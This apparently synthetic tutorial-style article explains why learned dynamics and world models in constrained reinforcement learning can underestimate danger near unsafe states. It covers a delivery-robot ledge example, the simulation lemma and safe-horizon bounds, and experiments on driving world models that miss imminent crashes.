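# Errors of Learned Dynamics Models Near Unsafe States in Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

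## How a constrained agent uses a learned model, and what is claimed about its errors

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward from its environment over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers usually call it a world model when it works on camera images or on a compressed "latent" state inferred from them. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, so a model-based safe agent looks for behaviour that earns high reward while the harm its model predicts stays under a limit. If the model is wrong, the real harm may exceed that limit, and the common worry is that the model is least reliable in the dangerous situations for which the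 limit exists.

For example, a delivery robot might have to reach a door by either crossing a narrow ledge or taking a much longer detour. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving by the ledge and 6 for arriving by the detour. A fall from the ledge ends the trip with no reward and incurs a cost of 1. Nothing else incurs a cost. The operators accept at most one fall per hundred trips.

### The constrained problem

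The usual formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the environment charges a cost for unsafe states or actions, separately from the reward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a convenient notation that keeps the dynamics visible. Let $J_r(\pi, f)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in a world with dynamics $f$, and $J_c(\pi, f)$ its expected total cost. With $f^*$ for the true dynamics and $d$ for the limit, the agent's problem is

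$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d.$$

The agent does not know $f^*$, so in the simplest case it solves the same problem with a learned approximation $\hat f$ in both places. The predicted cost is then $J_c(\pi, \hat f)$, and the realised cost is $J_c(\pi, f^*)$. If the predicted cost is below $d$ and the realised cost is above it, the agent violates a limit that it predicted it would respect. For the robot, $d = 0.01$ and $J_c$ is the probability of falling, since a trip contains at most one fall.

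This limit applies to an average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of stricter formulations, contrasts it with state-wise constraints, which require the cost of every transition to stay below a threshold. A robot that falls once in 200 trips satisfies the average limit but breaks a state-wise ban on falling. The two requirements coincide when $d = 0$ and costs are never negative, because even one fall would then raise the average above zero. The survey also separates methods claimed to be safe only after training has converged from those claimed to be safe during training as well. A count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing which claim was made for the method.

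### The learning loop

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, describe a complete agent of this kind. They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal past hazard zones and fragile objects. On one task, the agent begins with 5,000 steps of data from a random policy and fits a dynamics model and a cost model to them. At each step, the planner draws 500 candidate sequences of eight actions and runs them through the dynamics model. It discards the sequences with a predicted violation, ranks the rest by predicted reward, and draws new candidates that resemble the best twelve. If every candidate has a predicted violation, it keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost. After a few such rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, records the real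 next state and cost, and plans again. After each episode, the agent refits its models to the enlarged data set.

The safety check in this loop relies entirely on the model's predictions, and the robot finds out whether they were right only after it acts. If it wrongly predicts a safe crossing, it will fall, record the fall, and use that record to predict better next time. An agent that must learn from a fixed data set, with no further trials, cannot correct its model even in this way.

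Choosing each action by a new search, as this robot does, is called model predictive control. The other common use of a model is to generate imagined trajectories and train a policy on them. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), learned models generate states, rewards and costs over a finite horizon, and an ordinary model-free algorithm trains the policy on them while adjusting a weight on each predicted cost. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a policy may never use the model again once it is deployed, yet can keep the biases it picked up from imagined experience. The planning robot, by contrast, sees its true position before every step, so it can replan when it drifts towards the edge, but this helps only while a safe action is still available. Some systems both plan and train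 a policy on imagined trajectories, including the one in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025).

### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the cost

A predicted cost can be wrong because of an error in the dynamics model or in the learned cost model. If the robot's dynamics model predicts that the wheels will track straight along the ledge when in fact they slip, even a perfect cost model would rate the crossing as safe, because the state it receives looks safe. The predicted cost can also be wrong when the dynamics model correctly predicts a wheel over the edge, if the learned cost model labels that position harmless and gives it a cost of zero.

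Liu and colleagues train the two parts separately, and warn that the cost model may be unreliable because unsafe examples may form only a small part of the data. A classifier can then reach high overall accuracy by labelling everything safe. If one state in a hundred is unsafe, such a classifier is right 99% of the time. They therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe data in training.

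A failure can also come from neither part. If the designers left a hazard out of the cost function, the agent can enter it even with an accurate model. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from model error and warn that a final collision alone cannot show which component went wrong first. To attribute a failure to the dynamics model, an experiment needs to record the predicted state, the predicted cost, the chosen action and what actually followed.

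### One-step and multi-step error

One-step error compares the model's prediction with the real next state, starting from a real state. Planning needs more than one step, so the agent feeds each prediction back in as the next input:

$$\hat s_{t+h+1} = \hat f(\dots \hat f(\hat f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}) \dots, a_{t+h}).$$

From the second step on, the model starts from states it has predicted, which are already slightly off. To avoid this, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed training a model to output the result of a whole action sequence directly, in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*.

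How fast the error grows depends strongly on how stable the system is. If a one-dimensional system multiplies any existing deviation by $\rho$ at each step, and the model adds a new error $\varepsilon$ each time, the total error after $h$ steps is $\varepsilon(1-\rho^h)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$ this never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, but with $\rho = 1.1$ it passes $57\varepsilon$ after 20 steps. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found a similar pattern with neural networks trained on simulated linear systems. The error soon levelled off in stable systems. Accuracy fell quickly as systems approached instability, and in unstable systems the error grew too fast to plot.

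Many hazards lie where the physics is unstable, so a small error in a robot's predicted position can grow into a large one. On a flat floor, a robot that is a centimetre from its predicted position usually stays about a centimetre off. With a wheel half over an edge, the same centimetre can determine whether the robot rolls on or falls. This is a reason to expect poor long-range predictions near some hazards even where data is plentiful. It does not apply to a hazard such as a painted no-entry zone, which has the same physics as the floor around it.

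### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness, such as gusts of wind, that the robot could not predict with any amount of data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The robot has rarely driven on the worn stone of the ledge, so many different models of its grip there fit the data equally well, and more crossings would narrow them down. In the CMDP, even a perfect model of the ledge predicts some falls, at the correct rate, and the agent should count them in its predicted cost. Only epistemic uncertainty makes the predicted cost differ from the realised cost.

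The standard practical tool is the ensemble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) trains five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the same data. Each network outputs a probability distribution over next states, whose spread is meant to capture the randomness of the environment. Differences between the networks are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, because their predictions are similar where data are plentiful but nothing constrains them to be similar far from the data. Liu and colleagues measure these differences as the variance of the members' predictions. Their planner averages predicted reward over the members but uses the highest cost that any member predicts at each step, so a single member can mark a route as dangerous. Other planners add an uncertainty penalty, an extra cost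 where the members' predictions differ.

Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for error, because five networks trained on data with the same gap can all make the same mistake. Chua and colleagues also caution that the spread predicted by a single network takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, which is where a safety planner most needs it to be reliable.

### The claim in five links

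The worry about learned models and danger is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Hazardous states are rare in the training data.
2. The model's error is larger in those states.
3. The error is optimistic, meaning that it makes a dangerous action look safer than it is.
4. The planner selects the mispredicted behaviour.
5. Task reward hardly suffers, so the agent appears to be doing its job well.

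An agent can violate a constraint if its model underestimates danger and it selects actions that look safe because of that error, even if the other claims are false. The rarity of unsafe states in the training data and the model's larger error there explain how the underestimate arises. The claim about reward concerns whether someone watching only the score would notice the violation.

Unsafe outcomes are most likely to be rare in logs of competent behaviour. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that driving data consist almost entirely of interactions that ended safely, so a world model learns what follows a dangerous moment only from cases where nothing bad happened. For an agent that learns from scratch, Liu and colleagues call early violations inevitable, though their counts vary widely with the task and planner. Over the first 10,000 training steps, their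 cautious planner averaged 7 violations on the easiest task, or 0.07% of steps. A planner that used the same models but only subtracted a penalty for predicted cost averaged 746 on a harder task, or about 7.5%. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) recommends deliberately adding data from past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

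Even plentiful data from hazardous states may not include the particular action in the particular state that the planner has to evaluate. For example, a thousand recordings of a ledge are of little use for predicting a fast crossing if the robot never crossed it at speed.

Scarce data allow a learned model to have large errors but do not guarantee them. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that training controls a model's accuracy only on average over the collected data. If ledge crossings make up 0.1% of the data and the error there is a hundred times the error elsewhere, the average rises by only about 10%. Training can therefore leave a large error on the ledge that an average test score would barely reveal. However, a model that has learned well from the pavement how wheels grip stone might also predict the ledge well.

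The claim that a model's errors are optimistic needs its own evidence, because a model can err in either direction. Some models do overpredict safety. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that the driving models reproduce the safe endings that dominate their training data, and a cost classifier trained on mostly safe examples is also biased towards predicting safety. But neural networks have no general tendency to err optimistically when they extrapolate beyond their data. The robot's model could just as well predict a slip where the grip is fine. The robot would then take the detour, which harms nobody but loses four points of reward. This error might last a long time, because a robot that never crosses the ledge never collects the data to correct it.

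Even when a model's errors have no overall bias, they can be optimistic in the plans the planner selects. A planner that compares hundreds of candidates favours those with the best predictions, and some of these look good only because the model is wrong about them (the literature calls this model exploitation). Delgrange and colleagues give a stylised case in which the data-collecting policy almost never takes one action. That action leads to a region where all rewards are negative, but the model assigns a state there a reward of 20, so the best policy inside the model takes the action every time. In a CMDP, the dangerous plan must also offer more reward than the safe one. If the ledge were slower than the detour, the planner would have no reason to choose it, however safe the model predicted it to be.

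The same stylised case shows why the claim about reward must be made separately. In that case harm is part of the reward, so the agent's return collapses, which makes the mistake obvious. A CMDP measures harm separately from reward. Liu and colleagues observe that agents in the Safety Gym tasks earn the most reward by ignoring the constraints and driving straight at the goal. The planners with more violations earned slightly more reward than the cautious one. Violations reduce reward more in the ledge example, where a fall forfeits the whole trip, but a few falls per hundred trips would lower the average reward by only a few per cent, and the robot would still outscore one that always took the detour.

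## Mathematical results on model error and constraint violation

The difference between realised and predicted cost exactly equals the sum of the model's one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy meets it inside the model and by how much it changes later costs. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) turn this formula into an upper bound, the cost simulation lemma. The lemma explains how one error in a rarely visited state can push the cost past a safety limit, but it doesn't show how often learned models make such errors.

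### The cost simulation lemma

Most results of this kind discount the future, so that a cost incurred $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. From here on, $J_c(\pi, f)$ means the discounted total cost, and $f(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The occupancy of a state and action is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends there:

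$$\rho_f^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi, f).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to one. The total cost is then the average cost per step multiplied by the effective horizon:

$$J_c(\pi,f) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_f^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Now suppose the robot could travel inside its model for the first $j$ steps and in the real world from then on. Let $W_j$ be the expected cost of this mixed trip. $W_0$ is the realised cost, and $W_j$ approaches the predicted cost as $j$ grows. The trips behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, which follows the real dynamics in the first trip and the model in the second. Both trips then continue in the real world, where the expected cost from state $s'$ onwards is $V(s')$. The difference is therefore

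$$W_j - W_{j+1} = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_j,a_j)\sim \pi,\hat f}\big[\Delta(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad \Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim f^*(s,a)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat f(s,a)}V(s').$$

Adding these differences over all $j$ gives the exact formula:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*) - J_c(\pi,\hat f) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\hat f}^\pi(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a).$$

The term $\Delta(s,a)$ is positive where the model's error is optimistic, meaning that the real next state is, on average, more dangerous than the predicted one.

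To get a bound, Ma and colleagues replace each $\Delta$ by the largest value it could take. They assume that $V$ is $\beta$ times some function in a class $\mathcal{F}$, and define $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ as the largest difference between the averages that any function in $\mathcal{F}$ can have under the two distributions. After multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$, they obtain

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{f^*}^\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\hat f}^\pi(s,a)\big)c(s,a) \;\le\; \gamma\beta\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\hat f}^\pi(s,a)\,d_{\mathcal{F}}\big(\hat f(s,a), f^*(s,a)\big).$$

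The lemma is correct, but the proof in the paper's appendix contains two errors. One side has a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the other side lacks, and one of the two expectations uses the cost-to-go under the learned model instead of the real one.

If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, $V$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. $\mathcal{F}$ can then be the set of all functions with values between 0 and 1, which makes $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under the model and its probability in the real world. The gap in total cost is then at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is 9,900, so with an average error of 0.001, the real total cost can exceed the model's prediction by up to 9.9, where the maximum total cost is 100.

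The sum excludes errors at states the policy never visits inside the model, so a wrong prediction about the ledge does not affect a robot that plans to take the detour. The model also need not be accurate about what happens after a fall it fails to predict, because $V$ already includes the real cost of everything that follows. A wrong cost model adds a separate term, the average error in cost over the same occupancies, again multiplied by the effective horizon. In practice, nobody knows the dynamics errors in advance, but if they were known, one could add them to the predicted cost and plan safely. This is the idea behind the penalty that Ma and colleagues propose.

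### Why a low training loss is not enough

Training minimises the model's average error over the recorded data, whereas the lemma averages the error over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Suppose the delivery robot's log holds 10,000 transitions, of which 20 cross the ledge. The true chance of falling on a crossing is 0.05, and the model predicts no falls. If its other predictions are perfect, its average error over the log is 0.0001. A policy that crosses the ledge once in every 20-step trip spends 5% of its steps there, compared with 0.2% in the log, so the model's average error under that policy is 0.0025, which is 25 times as large. If the log contained no crossings, the training loss would not depend on the model's error on the ledge.

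Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separate these two influences. Their bound contains the model's error on the collected data, $\epsilon_m$, and the shift in policy, $\epsilon_\pi$, which is the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data:

$$J_r(\pi,f^*) \ge J_r(\pi,\hat f) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

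Even when $\epsilon_m = 0$, the bracket equals $4r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy shift of 0.01, this is 400 times the maximum reward per step. If rewards are never negative, no policy's return can exceed 100 times that maximum, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same reasoning applies if costs replace rewards.

The bound is so weak because it allows for a model that is useless wherever the new policy differs from the old one. Neural networks usually do better. Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them on a series of increasingly different policies. The error grew with the distance between the policies, but more slowly for models trained on more data. This is evidence against assuming that a model fails as soon as it is used outside its training data. However, the tests measured average error over the states that each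 new policy visited, which can be low even when the model predicts a hazard badly.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses a helicopter example to illustrate the mismatch between the training data and the states the policy visits. Engineers fit a model to samples near the desired flight path, but the policy learned from it flies into regions where the model is poor. The paper proposes repeatedly refitting the model to data from the current policy and from further exploration. When there is a safety constraint, the robot can learn the dynamics of unsafe states this way only by entering them.

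### The ledge in numbers

Suppose the robot's model predicts falls from the ledge at the rate found in the log. If the log has 20 crossings and one fall, the estimated risk is 0.05, so the robot avoids the ledge because the limit is 0.01. If the true probability of a fall is 0.05 per crossing, the chance that the log contains no falls is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36.

| Falls in 20 crossings | Probability | Predicted cost of the ledge | Chosen route | Realised cost |
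|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | ledge | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 | detour | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0.26 | 0.10 or more | detour | 0 |

In the first row, the robot predicts a cost of zero but incurs five times the limit. Its true average return is $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, because a fall earns nothing. The detour returns 6, and the ledge would still have the higher return if the detour returned 8. The model predicted a return of 10, so someone who watches only the return would see a shortfall of 5%.

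The robot's estimate has no bias, since its average over all possible logs is exactly 0.05. The bias comes from the planner, which uses the estimate only when it is low enough to pass. For any unbiased estimate $\hat C$ of a true cost $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat C \mid \hat C \le d] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat C] = C,$$

so the predictions that survive the safety check are, on average, too low. Even if one averages over all logs, including those that send the robot round by the detour, the realised cost is $0.36 \times 0.05 = 0.018$, which is still above the limit.

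More data would help, but the robot would need 90 recorded crossings to reduce the chance that its log contains no falls to 1%, and it would fall about four or five times while collecting them. To show with 95% confidence that a ledge meets the limit, it would need 299 crossings without a fall.

If the robot updates its count after every trip, its first fall will usually raise the estimate above 0.01, so the error causes roughly one fall per hazard. If the log is fixed, the robot keeps crossing and falls on one trip in twenty.

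The risk rises when the planner has many options. Suppose there are ten such ledges, each with the same 5% risk and its own 20 recorded crossings. The chance that at least one of them has a fall-free record is $1 - (1 - 0.36)^{10}$, or about 0.99. A planner looking for the best route that passes the safety check will almost certainly find a dangerous ledge with no falls in the log.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is often false for a neural network, because it uses data from one place to predict another. This generalisation makes the model safer if the dangerous place resembles the others. If the robot's model treats all ten ledges as the same stone, and each has the 5% risk, it has 200 crossings to learn from, and the chance that none of them contains a fall is about 0.00004. But generalisation makes the model less safe if the dangerous place is unlike the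 others. If nine ledges are sound and only one has the 5% risk, the pooled log usually contains about one fall in 200 crossings, an apparent risk of 0.005 for every ledge. The dangerous ledge then passes the check in about 92% of cases, compared with 36% when the robot counts each ledge separately.

### Reversed rankings of policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), published in May 2026, gives a formal definition of model exploitation. Two sets of dynamics $f$ and $f'$ are exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

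$$J_r(\pi,f) > J_r(\pi',f) \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi',f') > J_r(\pi,f').$$

If $f$ is the real world and $f'$ is the learned model, the model ranks the policy that is worse in the real world above the better one. This notion requires only that the set of policies contain one such wrongly ranked pair, so it is broader than the usual one, in which an optimiser picks behaviour because of a model error.

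The paper's main theorem shows that such pairs are almost unavoidable in any set that contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, a learned model either ranks all policies in their true order, assigns them all the same value, or reverses the order of at least one pair.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change would raise the real return while lowering the predicted one, a small step in that direction produces a pair of policies that the predicted return ranks wrongly. If no such change exists anywhere in the set of policies, the real and predicted returns must rise and fall together. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the two returns rise and fall together in one small region, they must do so everywhere. The result also covers the sets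 of all nearly optimal policies and all nearly deterministic policies, so restricting the agent to competent behaviour does not remove the problem.

A planner that compares a fixed list of plans has a finite set of policies, so the theorem does not apply to it. For finite sets, the paper gives an example with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, but it finds no general condition that separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

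The theorem concerns reward, but one can apply it to safety by treating negative cost as the reward. The paper does not draw this inference. On a rich set of policies, an imperfect model would then usually misjudge which of some pair of policies is more dangerous.

But a wrong ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. If two policies have real costs of 0.002 and 0.003 and the model swaps their order, both still satisfy a limit of 0.01. The robot on the ledge breaks its limit even though its model ranks the two routes correctly by reward and predicts zero cost for both. If the ledge is the only hazard, a model that predicts no falls gives every policy a cost of zero, which is the constant case that the theorem excludes. The inevitability result therefore gives less reason to expect constraint violations than the paper's title suggests.

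### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper examines how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Two models are called $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy's value exceeds the second's by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model, while the second's exceeds the first's by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other. The answer relies on a sharp bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

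The original simulation lemma assumes that the model can misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of probability at every step. Over a long horizon, this adds up to more than the total probability that exists. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, they prove that the real and predicted returns of any policy differ by at most

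$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $h = 100$, the original lemma gives a limit of 495 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100, while the new bound gives about 83. No better bound is possible in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their example, one set of dynamics keeps the agent in a good state forever, while the other moves it with probability $\delta$ at each step into a bad state that it never leaves. This worst case has the same structure as an irreversible fall that a learned model fails to predict.

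If two policies are reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ each way, the errors in their two returns must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so $B$ must exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\delta+(\varepsilon-1)^2}\,\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the maximum reward for a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps for $\delta = 0.01$ and about 5.5 steps for $\delta = 0.05$. The horizon grows roughly with the square root of $\varepsilon/\delta$, so doubling it requires a model with about a quarter of the error.

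The error $\delta$ in this formula is a maximum over all states and actions, not an average. In the ledge example, a model that misses the 5% risk has $\delta = 0.05$ even if its other predictions are perfect, and that one transition cuts the safe horizon to 5.5 steps. If the model gets some action's outcome completely wrong, $\delta = 1$ and the horizon falls to two steps. The agent cannot compute $\delta$ from its log, because the largest error may be in a state that the log does not contain. The cost simulation lemma is less strict because it does not count errors at hazards that the policy avoids inside the model. The safe horizon covers every pair of policies, so it depends on the largest error anywhere.

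Applying these results to cost is again an inference, but a straightforward one, because the algebra does not depend on rewards being desirable. A constraint compares one policy with a limit instead of comparing two policies, so $B$ is the more useful quantity here. If the predicted cost is at most $d - B$, the realised cost is at most $d$. The guarantee is very demanding when the margin is small. To hold the unpredicted cost to 0.01 with $\delta = 0.05$, the effective horizon could be no longer than about 1.2 steps. Shortening the horizon reduces the accumulated error, but a planner with so short a horizon would miss any danger that takes longer to develop, such as a slope too slippery to brake on.

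### Few data, abrupt dynamics and changed dynamics

In the ledge calculation, the model is wrong because it has too little data. Two other causes can produce an equally large error near a hazard, and they require different remedies.

The first is that motion changes almost instantly when a wheel hits a kerb or a robot tips over an edge, whereas neural networks tend to fit the smoothest curve through their data. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated this effect by simulating a ten-centimetre cube as it fell and rolled to rest. They varied only the stiffness of the contact between cube and ground, and tuned the networks separately for each of three stiffness settings. Networks trained on 5,000 rolls with the hardest contact predicted the next third of a second less accurately than networks trained on 50 rolls with the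 softest.

Extra data also helped much less with hard contact. Going from 50 rolls to 5,000 cut the gap between test and training error by a factor of more than 100 in the two softer settings but less than 10 in the hardest. Part of the difficulty is physical, because a tiny change in position can change which way a cube tips when it lands on its corner. To measure this part, Parmar and colleagues gave the exact simulator the same noisy measurements as the networks. For hard contact, the simulator's error accounted for only about half of the networks' training error.

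The real effect may be larger, because even in the hardest setting the cube sank 12 millimetres into the ground, far more than most real objects would. The experiment shows that abrupt contact is hard to learn, but it could not test whether this leads to violations, because the cube had no motors, policy or safety limit. Abrupt contact also occurs outside hazardous situations. A walking robot makes abrupt contact with the ground at every step, so it may have plenty of data on it.

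The other cause is a change in the dynamics after training. Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge 10,000 times in dry weather and has correctly learned that it falls once in a thousand crossings. Rain then raises the risk to 0.05. The model has plenty of data and describes the dry ledge accurately, yet its prediction is now too low by a factor of 50. The total variation distance $D$ obeys the triangle inequality

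$$D(\hat f, f_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; D(\hat f, f_{\text{old}}) + D(f_{\text{old}}, f_{\text{new}}).$$

More data from the old conditions can shrink the first term on the right but not the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* links its definition to two well-known problems of this kind. One is the gap between a simulator and the physical system the controller later runs on. The other is the Lucas critique in economics, the warning that a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to the policy. For example, pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops may step in front of it more often, which makes the robot's old data on pedestrians misleading.

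All three causes enter the lemma through the same error term, but they need different remedies. More crossings would fix the shortage of logged data. Abrupt contact may need a different type of model, such as one with contact physics built in. Changed dynamics require the robot to detect the change and gather new data. An experiment that reports only a large prediction error near a hazard does not show which of these remedies would work.

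### The sign of the error

The bounds do not show whether a learned model underestimates or overestimates danger. The exact formula keeps the sign of $\Delta$, so an optimistic error in one place can cancel a pessimistic one in another. Each bound discards the sign by assuming the worst case. Lobel and Parr's conditions are symmetric between the real and the learned dynamics, so the same $\delta$ is compatible with a model that misses every fall and with one that predicts falls where none would occur.

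If a model's estimates of danger are unbiased before the safety check, those that pass it are too low on average. Without that assumption, selection alone does not determine the direction of the average error. The plans that pass can still be safe if the model overestimates danger by a wide enough margin to begin with.

Janner and colleagues provide limited evidence against the worry that policy optimisation exploits model errors. Across their simulated locomotion tasks, the learned models tended to underestimate the real return, even for policies trained on the models' own predictions. But their method kept the model-generated trajectories short and started them from real states, which leaves an optimiser little room to exploit errors. They also measured reward, and a model that underestimates reward can still underestimate a rare cost.

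Networks tend to smooth over abrupt changes, which can make two models trained on the same log err in opposite directions at the same ledge, depending on what they predict. If a network smooths the probability of falling, it predicts some risk on solid ground close to the edge, and a planner with a strict risk limit will keep well away. If it instead predicts a single average next state, a 5% chance of dropping one metre becomes a certain drop of five centimetres, and a cost function that penalizes only real falls would assign no cost to the crossing.

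## Direct measurements of where world models mispredict danger

The mathematics does not determine whether a learned model tends to underestimate or overestimate danger, so researchers have to compare predictions with recorded outcomes. The clearest comparison so far comes from driving, where two existing video models missed about nine in ten crashes that were half a second away.

### Predicting real accidents

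*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses real dashcam footage to test its argument about safe endings in driving logs. It evaluates two existing world models, Vista and GEM, which each take a camera image and a path for the car carrying the camera, and generate a short video of what follows. The researchers chose 100 recorded accidents involving the camera car and started the predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They gave the models no information about how other road users would move. Annotators who did not know which model had produced each video noted whether it showed a collision.

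When started half a second before impact, Vista generated videos containing a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, and GEM did so in 12. Both models did even worse from earlier starting points. The conflict is usually visible in the image half a second before impact, so the difficulty of predicting far ahead can't explain the result at that point.

The researchers also trained a model of their own, the neutral world model, on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and videos from the accident collection MM-AU. About 41% of its training samples showed a crash. They gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the image showing other road users, because the background otherwise dominates the training loss. This model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes.

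A model that predicted crashes everywhere would score even higher, so the researchers also ran all three models on 50 safe clips from the accident collection. Vista and GEM each generated one false collision, and the neutral model generated four. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from another data set, no model had a false collision rate above 1%. The safe clips from the accident collection show traffic before anything abnormal happened, so they test for false alarms in calm traffic, not in near misses.

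Even a low false alarm rate could be a problem on the road, where crashes are very rare. If one clip in 10,000 led to a crash, a model that caught 86% of crashes and had a false alarm rate of 1% would raise over 100 false alarms for every crash it caught.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions predicted 0.5 s before impact (100 accidents) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions (50 safe clips, same collection) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
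| Driving score when choosing between two paths (200 scenes) | 0.637 | – | 0.783 |
| Correct choices before a dummy crosses (30 frames) | 100% | – | 90% |
| Correct choices once the dummy is crossing (30 frames) | 30% | – | 100% |

### How the crash disappears from the prediction

The annotators also sorted the collision-free videos by why no crash occurred. With both Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the camera car did not follow the path the researchers had specified, for example because it slowed down or stopped before the conflict. In many other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, either because they moved at similar speeds or because the scene froze. These two failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In the rest, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and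 the two collide. In Vista's generated video the van disappears, and in GEM's the car stops.

A model that departs from the specified path is especially misleading for a planner. If the planner requests a prediction of what happens when the car keeps driving, and the model generates a video of the car braking, the planner will rate continuing to drive as safe. The video might accurately predict the result of braking, but the planner uses it to evaluate a different action.

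The specified path may also have influenced the results for predictions starting half a second before impact. The researchers took the path from the accident recording and gave it as four positions, the first of them five frames after the start. The frames appear to be a sixth of a second apart, so all four positions come after the impact, the first by about a third of a second. If the impact stopped the real car abruptly, the path would show this. The neutral model trained on accident videos with such paths, so it could have learned that a sudden stop usually means a crash, whereas Vista and GEM might treat it as ordinary braking. Repeating the test with paths that continue as if there had been no impact would show how much of the gap comes from this clue.

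The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos. The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in design and training loss as well as data. Its training videos came from the same collection as the test accidents, though not from the same recordings. Isolating the effect of the accident videos would require training the same model with and without them.

### From wrong predictions to wrong choices

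The study also tested whether these errors affect decisions, using candidate paths that contain no trace of a crash. The first test used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving scenes. Two driving policies each proposed a path, and the researchers selected 200 scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale and the other below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half the scenes. The world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort.

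Always choosing the better path would have given an average score of 0.959. Choosing with Vista's videos gave 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model's gave 0.783. Choosing at random would have given between 0.48 and 0.58, because of how the researchers selected the scenes. Judging by these scores, Vista's predictions led to the better path in roughly six scenes out of ten, and the neutral model's in roughly eight. A real driving system would rarely face such stark choices, so these figures don't estimate how often it would choose badly on the road.

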